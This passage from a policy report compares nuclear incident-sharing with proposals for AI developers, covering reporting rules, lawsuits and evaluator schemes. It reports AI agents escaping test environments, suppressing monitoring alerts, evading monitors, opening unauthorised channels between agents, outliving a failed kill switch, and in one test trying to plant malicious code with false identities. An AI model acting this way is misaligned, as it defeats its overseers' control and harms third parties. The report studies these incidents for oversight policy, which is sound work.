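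Incident-reporting rules also do not cover early warnings about a model's capabilities. If testers discover that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, no agent has exceeded its limits, so there is no incident or near miss to report. In the EU, companies that signed the code of practice must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks, including their evaluation results, but their competitors do not receive it.

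Frances Green of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, summarised what companies should report and to whom.

| Recipient | What the company should send |
|---|---|
| Anyone whose systems the agent compromised or used, even if they were not its final target | Notice, with timelines and transcripts for the people responding |
| Model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers in the same supply chain | Lessons learned |
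| CISA and law enforcement | The reports that existing law requires |
| NIST's and the NSA's centres for super intelligence | Voluntary reports of incidents and near misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why |
| The public | Information when and where rules require it |

A rival developer would therefore hear of an incident directly only if the agent had used the rival's systems or the rival belonged to the same supply chain. The two federal centres could analyse the reports and circulate the lessons, as the NRC does when it sends a notice to the whole industry, but the document does not require companies to send them any reports. Each company is also supposed to set its own criteria for severity, and the agencies left a common scale for future work, so officials could not easily compare reports from different companies.

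The guidance also says that if an incident happens during training, the company should choose a recovery procedure that does not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. Training a model against the behaviour its monitors caught might produce a model that avoids the monitors. Anyone writing up lessons for other developers would have to be careful about recommending this fix, because it could appear to work at every company that adopted it.

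Green expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits for whether a company behaved reasonably. She notes that the document does not mention legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers out of court. She advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve that protection. This is ordinary advice, but other companies can learn little from an investigation that lawyers direct in order to keep it confidential.

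### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, is meant to turn such voluntary reports into a system. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends on 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of problems such as breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

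In October the task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Its first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, is a useful example of a control incident without hacking in the usual sense. But according to Stan, members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, so it was unclear what consequences a company would face for reporting late. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents on 12 November, which suggests that the system was still unfinished.

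Developers may also hesitate to report to the force because one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has been investigating AI developers. Unlike a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA, a developer cannot be sure that its report will be kept from people who can punish it.

On 13 November the force changed its tone and encouraged regulators to go easier on organisations after cyber incidents for at least 12 months. *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks* (Uren, 2026) quotes its argument that a wave of strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing". The nuclear industry argues for confidentiality in almost the same terms.

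Accounts differ on whom the liability relief would protect. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, summarising a Bloomberg report in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, presents it as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Uren describes it as leniency for organisations that fall victim to attacks. The statement's wording favours Uren's reading, since it refers to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", according to Geller in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. That describes a hospital or a bank whose defences AI has overtaken. The description would fit Hugging Face in July 2026 but would hardly fit OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack.

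The relief is therefore a weak safe harbour for frontier developers. It is also only a request that regulators use their discretion, and it does not bind state attorneys general or people who sue for damages. A 2015 law that gives companies some protection when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, according to CNA.

By early December, Congress had not settled what AI developers must report to the government. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in September that Senator Ed Markey had proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks. Such a board could supply the independent investigations that the GovAI brief asks for. In October, lawmakers and legal experts were still debating whether developers were liable under existing anti-hacking law, under FTC rules or only under some new law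 (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). On 2 December, House Democrats said they planned to investigate AI companies and seek new regulation, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). Britain's government at least took up the right problem in October, when it promised to look at how near misses could be identified and reported so that others learn from them quickly (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026).

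### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, three days after the task force's statement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Its title page does not mention SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls while it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he describes. No court has yet tested these claims.

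The complaint also states that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major developer had found, and that it would continue to share information with the office.

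If the figure is right, it helps answer the worry that near-miss reports would overwhelm officials. An agency would receive about 480 reports a year if each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members had 80 such events, a tenth of the number American nuclear plants filed in 1981. The real number could be much higher, because the complaint does not define a loss of control and a rule on near misses would also cover failed attempts. But an AI agency could sort most of the reports with a short sheet like INPO's.

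The suit gives developers a reason to disclose less, because Bonta built part of his case from what OpenAI had published. For example, he cited its October report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other states have used published reports similarly. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena that used OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical timeline to define the incident.

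The suit also makes silence risky. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. He alleges that the company deceived the public, and a developer that hid its failures while advertising its safety could face the same charge. A company's lawyers will probably recommend cautious disclosure, admitting that an event happened but saying little about why.

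There is no direct evidence yet of how developers have responded. Alabama's subpoena did not stop OpenAI from later publishing both of the findings that Bonta cites. But that was before California sued, and the company may have expected outside researchers to expose the incidents anyway.

SB 53 would not solve this problem even with a lower threshold. It keeps incident reports out of the state's public records, but the Office of Emergency Services may share them with other state agencies, and the attorney general enforces the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

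## Which conditions of the nuclear exchange hold among AI developers

INPO began in an industry with unusual advantages. In 1979, American utilities did not sell power in one another's territories, ran similar reactors and answered to a regulator that could shut them down. AI developers lack some of these advantages, but in autumn 2026 two academics argued that the developers should still learn from the nuclear industry.

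David Victor, who teaches public policy at the University of California San Diego and sits on INPO's advisory board, wrote in the Los Angeles Times in September that regulation involves two jobs, learning about new risks and imposing binding rules with penalties. He says INPO does the first job, and that AI executives who call for regulation mostly want a similar body. He proposes that a few big companies working in the United States form a consortium for peer review and expand it later. The two jobs are somewhat less separate than he suggests, since utilities learned from INPO partly because a bad grade embarrassed their chief executives and could cost them money.

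In October the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, called the largest AI companies hostages of one another, as Rees had called the utilities, but for a different reason. If one company pushes ahead recklessly, he argues, others may feel compelled to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take that as permission. Rees's utilities were moved by fear of shared damage, which favours exchanging warnings. The urge to keep up can work against such an exchange, because news of a rival's progress may make a company hurry.

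| Condition | American nuclear industry | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident harms all | The public, regulators and lenders blamed the whole industry | Partly holds |
| Members do not compete on what they share | Regional monopolies in 1979 | Fails for capabilities, partly holds for safety failures |
| Similar equipment | A few types of reactor | Mostly holds |
| Few members | 26 utilities in 2011 | Holds for now among American developers |
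| Strong regulator behind the private body | The NRC can shut a plant | Fails in the United States |
| Insurer that prices safety | NEIL | Fails |
| Staff who can be lent | A third of INPO's technical staff | Partly holds |
| Lessons safe to circulate | Nearly all | Fails for many capability findings |

### When one company fails

Australia offers the clearest sign that governments will hold every developer responsible for one developer's failure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The prime minister disclosed the breach on 23 September (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). On 10 November his government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, including OpenAI's rivals, with a new regulator and significant penalties (Piper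 Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026).

Investors seem to distinguish between companies more than governments do. Anthropic listed its shares in November, the same month California sued OpenAI, and the price rose 17 per cent in one day, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. This is slight evidence, because early share prices reflect many things besides safety. But a customer who loses faith in one AI developer can move to another, whereas a household in 1979 could not change its electricity company. A developer may gain from a rival's embarrassing accident, unless the accident is bad enough to turn people against AI in general.

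American law also ties nuclear operators together financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage to the public than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of the other large reactors must contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. No such law makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents.

Victor doubts that any escape by an AI agent has yet been serious enough to prompt a real system of self-regulation. The nuclear precedent supports him, since the near miss at Davis-Besse did not lead operators to set up an exchange either.

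### Competition over what members share

A utility in 1979 lost no customers if a distant utility ran its reactor better, so it could share good ideas freely. This was no longer true of reactors that passed to competing owners after states opened their power markets, yet no operator left INPO. Hausman's figures show no decline in safety, but nobody seems to have measured whether the competing owners reported less, or less frankly, than before. They may have become less candid without outsiders noticing.

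Rival electricity sellers can cooperate easily because they all deliver the same product and no seller's reliability matters much to the others. If a shared lesson lets a competitor's 1,000-megawatt reactor run for one more percentage point of the year, it adds 10 megawatts on average. In a regional market that uses 90,000 megawatts, that increases supply by about 0.01 per cent, which will hardly move the price. The owner that shared the lesson loses almost nothing, and sharing it lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt everybody.

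AI developers' products differ, and customers often choose the most capable one, so a company can lose a lot of business by sharing a finding that helps a rival build a better model. Safety failures are less sensitive, since a rival learns little about training a stronger agent from a report that an agent escaped from a badly configured test. Admitting these failures is still awkward, because developers advertise their safety and a bank choosing between two models may care which company's agents have escaped.

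Anthropic's conduct gives an idea of how far a company will go on safety voluntarily. It delayed the start of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports that the company plans to try waiting 14 days after training a model before using it in research on later models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between the wait he will adopt alone and the one he wants imposed on everybody is probably a fair measure of competitive pressure.

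### Similar systems and few developers

Developers train their models in broadly similar ways and run them as agents inside similar test environments. Fladgate reports that in September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that agents had escaped such environments. The agents had also got round guardrails, set up unauthorised channels to communicate with one another and evaded monitoring. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Any company that relies on such a switch could learn from that failure, just as the misleading water level at Davis-Besse was relevant to every operator of a pressurised-water reactor.

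Lessons about a particular AI model do not last as long as lessons about reactor equipment. A reactor may keep the same type of relief valve for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a related point, warning that certifying a system at one moment does not work if it changes between measurements. Lessons about faults in test environments, monitors and kill switches are the nearest equivalent to the nuclear lessons, because those faults are likely to outlive any one model.

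Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A developer that later learns of a dangerous flaw can warn users but cannot recall the copies. Victor therefore expects reviews of open and closed models to differ.

He counts the small number of leading developers as an advantage, since a handful of them could cover most of the frontier market, which the United States and China dominate. In a group of six, members can easily notice who has stopped reporting. They can also guess who wrote an unsigned report, so leaving out the company's name would not protect it. Utilities had less to lose and were willing to be named to one another.

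Deciding who belongs is harder. Reactor operators need a licence, so INPO always knew whom to invite. A company becomes a frontier developer gradually, so an exchange that starts with the current leaders may miss later entrants. Victor warns that if the industry waits, more companies in the United States, China and other countries will reach the frontier, bringing new ideas and new risks. A consortium of American firms would meet the condition of having few members only by excluding some developers whose accidents could harm its members.

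### The regulator and the insurer

At Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism had most effect once the NRC had shut the plant and could keep it shut. No American official has that power over an AI model. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted on 2 December that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills for independent audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut dangerous systems down, but none has become law, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*. States have gone further. California and New York have reporting laws, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

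Victor considers this the biggest problem for self-regulation in AI. He says companies in finance, biotechnology and aviation police themselves because they fear disaster and know the government may impose harsher rules. He thinks Washington can no longer make that threat credibly, whoever is president. Australia's announcement suggests that other governments still can. California's suit against OpenAI is also a kind of threat, but a lawsuit punishes a company for what it did, while the NRC can stop a plant from operating.

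The threat from Congress may grow when a new one takes office in January 2027. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, but overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win majorities that large. Such a law would give AI a rough equivalent of the Licensee Event Report without giving anyone the power to shut a developer down. Axios reports that Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases.

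AI developers also have nothing like NEIL, whose members in effect pay for damage to one another's plants and so have a financial interest in how carefully the others operate. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, most of the harm falls on that organisation, and the developer does not lose its model.

A liability insurer could charge careless developers more, but it would need a way to identify them, as NEIL can with INPO's grades. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and testers do not report the uncertainty in their results. An insurer that started now would also have few past losses from which to calculate a premium. The largest developers can probably pay for small accidents themselves, and no private insurer could cover the worst. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants companies to stay liable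 for harm even if they follow new safety rules, which would at least preserve the financial risk on which such insurance depends.

### Staff who can be lent

INPO's evaluations depend on loaned staff, and an operator will probably listen to someone who has run a similar plant. Victor doubts that AI companies would lend people as freely, since few will want to part with key employees or risk losing their intellectual property. He suggests that a review body hire permanent staff instead, and believes enough top engineers worry about AI to fill it if the salaries are good. But permanent reviewers lose touch with a field that changes this fast, and they do not take what they have learned back to a developer.

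AI companies already give a few outsiders access to their internal systems. In October 2026 Anthropic gave this access to six employees of METR, the research organisation that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who had welcomed SAFE's attention to near misses, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

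Six people who work all year, with a few weeks of holiday, provide nearly 290 person-weeks, compared with about 50 a year from an INPO team. That team has 20 people, who spend about five weeks on a site every two years, including preparation and writing. Krell still has a point, because the INPO team works through nine established areas at a plant that changes slowly and that the NRC also inspects. METR's staff have to work out what to examine while the company builds its next model.

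### Findings that are dangerous to circulate

A warning about a stuck relief valve is of little use to a thief and gives competitors no significant advantage. INPO could therefore send its lessons to every operator, which let more plants act on them. An AI developer that has found a dangerous capability cannot assume that a warning about it would be equally harmless.

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which are meant to protect private data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, according to Axios, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. Other developers would want to know about such a finding to check their own models, and what they learned would depend on how much Anthropic told them.

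| What the report contains | How a careful developer could use it | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| That a model has the capability | Test its own models for it | Rivals and criminals learn that the goal is within reach and try for it |
| How testers brought it out | Repeat the test exactly | Someone uses the same method on another model |
| What the model produced | Help defenders fix the weakness | Someone uses the attack or recipe directly |
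| How the model acquired it | Predict whether its next model will have it | Rivals train their models to have it |

A company can leave everything in the lower three rows out of a warning, but a useful warning has to reveal that the capability exists. Bhardwaj's kind of hostage matters here. A cautious rival would see the news as a reason to test its models, while an ambitious one might see it as proof that it had fallen behind. Both reactions will probably occur within the same company.

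The number of recipients also matters more than it did for utilities. If each organisation that receives a dangerous finding has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is about 10 per cent for the five other members of the Frontier Model Forum, and about 91 per cent for 120 organisations, roughly the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but any similar figure gives the same pattern. A detailed capability finding should therefore go only to the organisations that can act on it, unlike a nuclear lesson, which should go to as many plants as possible.

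Whoever collects the findings also becomes a target for spies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, tests of frontier models, unlike examinations of stockbrokers, will soon produce secrets that matter to national security. The article predicts that a body with early access to every developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets. Too much secrecy is also a risk, because if nobody dares to examine a dangerous capability, the United States might first learn of it from an adversary.

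OpenAI is apparently prepared to reveal how capable its models are becoming. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity as a common measure and agree on limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better, Asianet Newsable reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

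perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower. A rival that sees the number learns how strong the model is but little about how the company trained it. The scores are comparable only if developers use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. A low perplexity also does not tell anyone whether the model can design a pathogen, so it could complement warnings about particular dangers but not replace them.

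Findings about behaviour, such as those in the public reports on Hugging Face, are mostly easier to share than findings about capability. But if agents escaped using a new hacking technique, an account of the escape would also describe the technique.

### Cartels, moats and self-policing

Smaller companies suspect that safety is a pretext. In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, similarly called Amodei's proposals for legislation regulatory capture, meaning that they would turn regulation to the advantage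 of the companies it covers. He argued that large developers can spread the fixed costs of audits over one family of models, while businesses with many small custom models cannot.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has more power to act on the suspicion. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate, Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging", or trying to keep competitors out.

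These objections apply much more to an agreement on pace than to an exchange of warnings. If rivals promise one another not to train models beyond a certain level, they restrict what they will sell, which is close to what the Sherman Act was written to prevent, so Pachocki's common limits would need legal protection. Telling rivals how an agent escaped does not restrict anyone's products. Critics who want to protect small developers should perhaps want such warnings to circulate, since small developers have fewer people to discover the problem themselves.

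Developers excluded from an exchange could still fairly complain. They would miss its warnings, and they could lose business if customers came to see membership as proof of safety. INPO largely avoided this problem because every licensed operator joined. An AI exchange that limited membership to keep dangerous findings from spreading would have to explain each rejection, and the rejected company would have reason to suspect its rivals' motives.

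Gomez competes with the companies he criticises. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who called the industry's warnings irresponsible, sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown. Their interests do not make them wrong, but their claims deserve the same caution as Amodei's.

Other critics object that the industry would be judging itself. Senator Bernie Sanders called in September for binding international rules instead of the industry's voluntary standards, and Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme gives them some support, because when nobody checked or punished its members, they did not cut pollution faster than other companies. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

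Victor replies that outsiders often don't know what to look for, and that a review by such people can be worse than none. He is probably right about who has the expertise. But utilities accepted criticism from expert peers partly because the NRC backed those peers, and Victor doubts that any American government can do the same for AI.

### Three ways to check developers

The companies and the White House have proposed three kinds of checker, and the first, outside evaluators, is already at work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets outside evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have company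 computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to these in public without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. METR has the highest, while SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has the lowest and needs approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which INPO does not let plants do.

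Evaluators inside a company can notice problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose well before the final version of a model, and that some risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the timing of the breach supports the argument.

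Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the Accord's four layers: controls during training and use, an internal team that verifies the controls and fixes problems, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that reads the audits and enforces repairs. The last layer resembles INPO's practice of going to a utility's board when managers do not respond. But INPO could bring the board its own findings and eventually suspend the utility, whereas the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and President Trump described it as "morally binding".

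The third checker would be the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up. It grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Under his plan, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three companies also wanted federal oversight, but the White House's draft order did not win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed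 creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

The remaining plan is for a body like FINRA, but with no government agency above it. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the body would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier promises require, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the federal centre that already tests some of them. They did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round.

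| | INPO | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | White House Accord | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Permanent staff and peers from other operators | Outside organisations, including METR | The company's own teams and an outside auditor | Auditors that it certifies, and perhaps its own testers |
| Who picks the checkers | INPO | Anthropic | Apparently each company | Undecided |
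| Who learns the results | The operator, and in part the NRC and insurer | Anthropic and, with redactions, the public | A committee of the company's board | Undecided |
| What can follow if a company ignores them | Pressure from other chief executives, loss of membership and insurance | METR can say so publicly | The board committee can act | No powers announced |
| Whether lessons reach other companies | Yes, as reports with recommendations | Only through what evaluators publish | No stated duty | Possibly, through incident reports |

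The last row matters most for an exchange. An INPO evaluator who sees a good repair at one plant can describe it at the next, and INPO's analysts can warn every operator at once. METR's staff may see something at Anthropic that OpenAI urgently needs to know, but it is not clear that they could tell OpenAI before publishing. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly, which would let them pass on warnings but not oblige them to. Of the three, only the planned authority would have incident reporting as one of its duties, and its planners have not said who would receive the reports.

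Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to open the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In September they were considering candidates to lead and advise it, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. They had not yet approached all of the candidates. By early December there was no reliable report that the authority had opened.

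## How an exchange of early-warning findings among AI developers could work

No organisation yet collects early-warning findings from rival AI developers, asks the others to test them and checks what each developer did in response. Developers have tried parts of this. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* described a pilot in which AI companies would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them, though nobody yet knew the best way to share this information.

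*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety information to governments, one another and independent experts, with governments receiving the most. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, rail and dams, and draws lessons for AI.

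Neither design covers every step from a test result to a change in practice. Kolt and colleagues did not specify when a developer should report. Wei and Heim studied events that caused harm or could have, but a surprising test score may come long before any such event. The invented case below illustrates a procedure that combines their proposals with INPO's methods. Six developers, A to F, belong to an exchange with a small permanent staff, called the coordinator. In March 2027, A gets a surprising test result. The companies, dates and scores are invented, as is any rule without a named source.

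### What triggers a report

A developer could report when its model reaches a capability it considers dangerous. Under a similar commitment in its framework, one company aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it may also consider telling other organisations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this commitment half marks because words such as "may" and "aim to" leave so much open. The warning would also come only after the danger had arrived.

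Apollo Research recommends that developers share precursors of dangerous capabilities as soon as they identify them, before releasing the model. It proposes defining zones short of a "red line", so that developers would have reason to report a model's progress before it reached the line. A hospital study that Wei and Heim cite supports early reporting. It found that 82 per cent of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent had caused major harm, so a reporting system limited to major harm would have missed nearly all of them.

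An early trigger needs a precise definition, because companies exploit loose ones. Wei and Heim describe how some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13 per cent. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously.

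The exchange could deal with both problems by making the tests a condition of membership. Every three months, each member would run the same precursor tasks on its newest model, finished or not. A precursor task is harmless but uses the skills that a dangerous one would need. A member would have to notify the exchange if its newest model scored more than 15 percentage points higher than its previous one. It would also have to report anything else that surprised its testers and could matter to other developers, since no fixed list can cover everything.

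On 2 March 2027, A's testers give an unfinished model 200 questions about why ordinary experiments with baker's yeast failed. Someone who can diagnose such failures could also fix a failing attempt to grow something dangerous. A's previous model answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly, and the new one answers 68 per cent. The 27-point rise exceeds the limit, so A must notify the exchange.

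A regular schedule also limits how long a warning sign can go unseen, which a deadline that starts at discovery cannot do. Managers may still withhold a notice that their testers think necessary. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of staff, such as pilots, dispatchers and technicians, according to Wei and Heim. An AI exchange could likewise let individual testers write to the coordinator. Some of the aviation programmes depend on trade unions, which are rare in AI companies, so testers would need other protection from their employers.

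### What the report contains

Kolt and colleagues sort information by who should see it. Only governments would learn how a developer built its model, including the architecture, training methods and data. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards in use. A report on a dangerous use of a model would describe the use but not how the developer trained the model.

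The proposal acknowledges that some facts belong on both sides of this line. In its biology examples, a list of the biological data in a model's training set goes only to governments, but rivals may see a decision to leave out certain papers on dangerous biology, because that counts as a safeguard. This matters for A because its rivals will first want to know why the score jumped, and the cause may be a training method that A regards as its main advantage.

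A sends a one-page notice on Friday 5 March, a working day inside the four that the SAFE draft allows for a first report.

| Field | What A writes | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | An unfinished model and 200 questions on failed yeast experiments | Members |
| Result | 68 per cent correct, against 41 per cent for the previous model | Members |
| Method | Standard prompts, no extra tools, safeguards switched off | Members |
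| Possible explanations | A real gain in skill, or questions that leaked into the training data | Members |
| Action so far | Only a named group of employees may use the model | Members |
| Changes in training | A new method for teaching the model to reason about experiments | A government recipient only |

A should say in the notice that it does not yet know which explanation is right. Wei and Heim suggest a similar phased approach for severe AI incidents, in which the organisation files a quick first report and amends it as it investigates.

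Findings about behaviour need different fields. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, proposes that a near-miss record cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and the effects. Those fields suit a test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, in which agents given a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm, so the testers would have had almost nothing to enter on a form limited to damage.

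### Who receives it

Most designs put an intermediary between the developer that finds something and the people who need to know. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse that would collect evidence of capabilities with both harmful and defensive uses and guide early sharing between developers, American agencies and other companies. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) described a centre that would receive flaw reports and route them to everyone able to help fix the flaws, including suppliers of training data. The designers disagree more about who should run the intermediary.

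| Who could run it | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Can investigate and impose penalties | Developers will fear the penalties and say less |
| A government body that does not regulate AI | Cannot punish those who report | Developers may see no reason to take part |
| A private body that the developers fund | Knows the work and can move quickly | Its funders may prefer mild findings |

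The case for reporting to a regulator is that regulatory pressure works. Wei and Heim report that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average where companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, proposes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, as the clearinghouse. The bureau could tell defenders about a capability before it became public, but AI developers have reasons to be careful in dealing with the bureau.

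Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems work well for both punishment and learning, and they suggest building a separate system for each. The usual example of a system for learning is in aviation, where NASA has received more than two million reports. American railways copied that system, also with NASA as host, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. A trustworthy host therefore does not guarantee that companies will take part.

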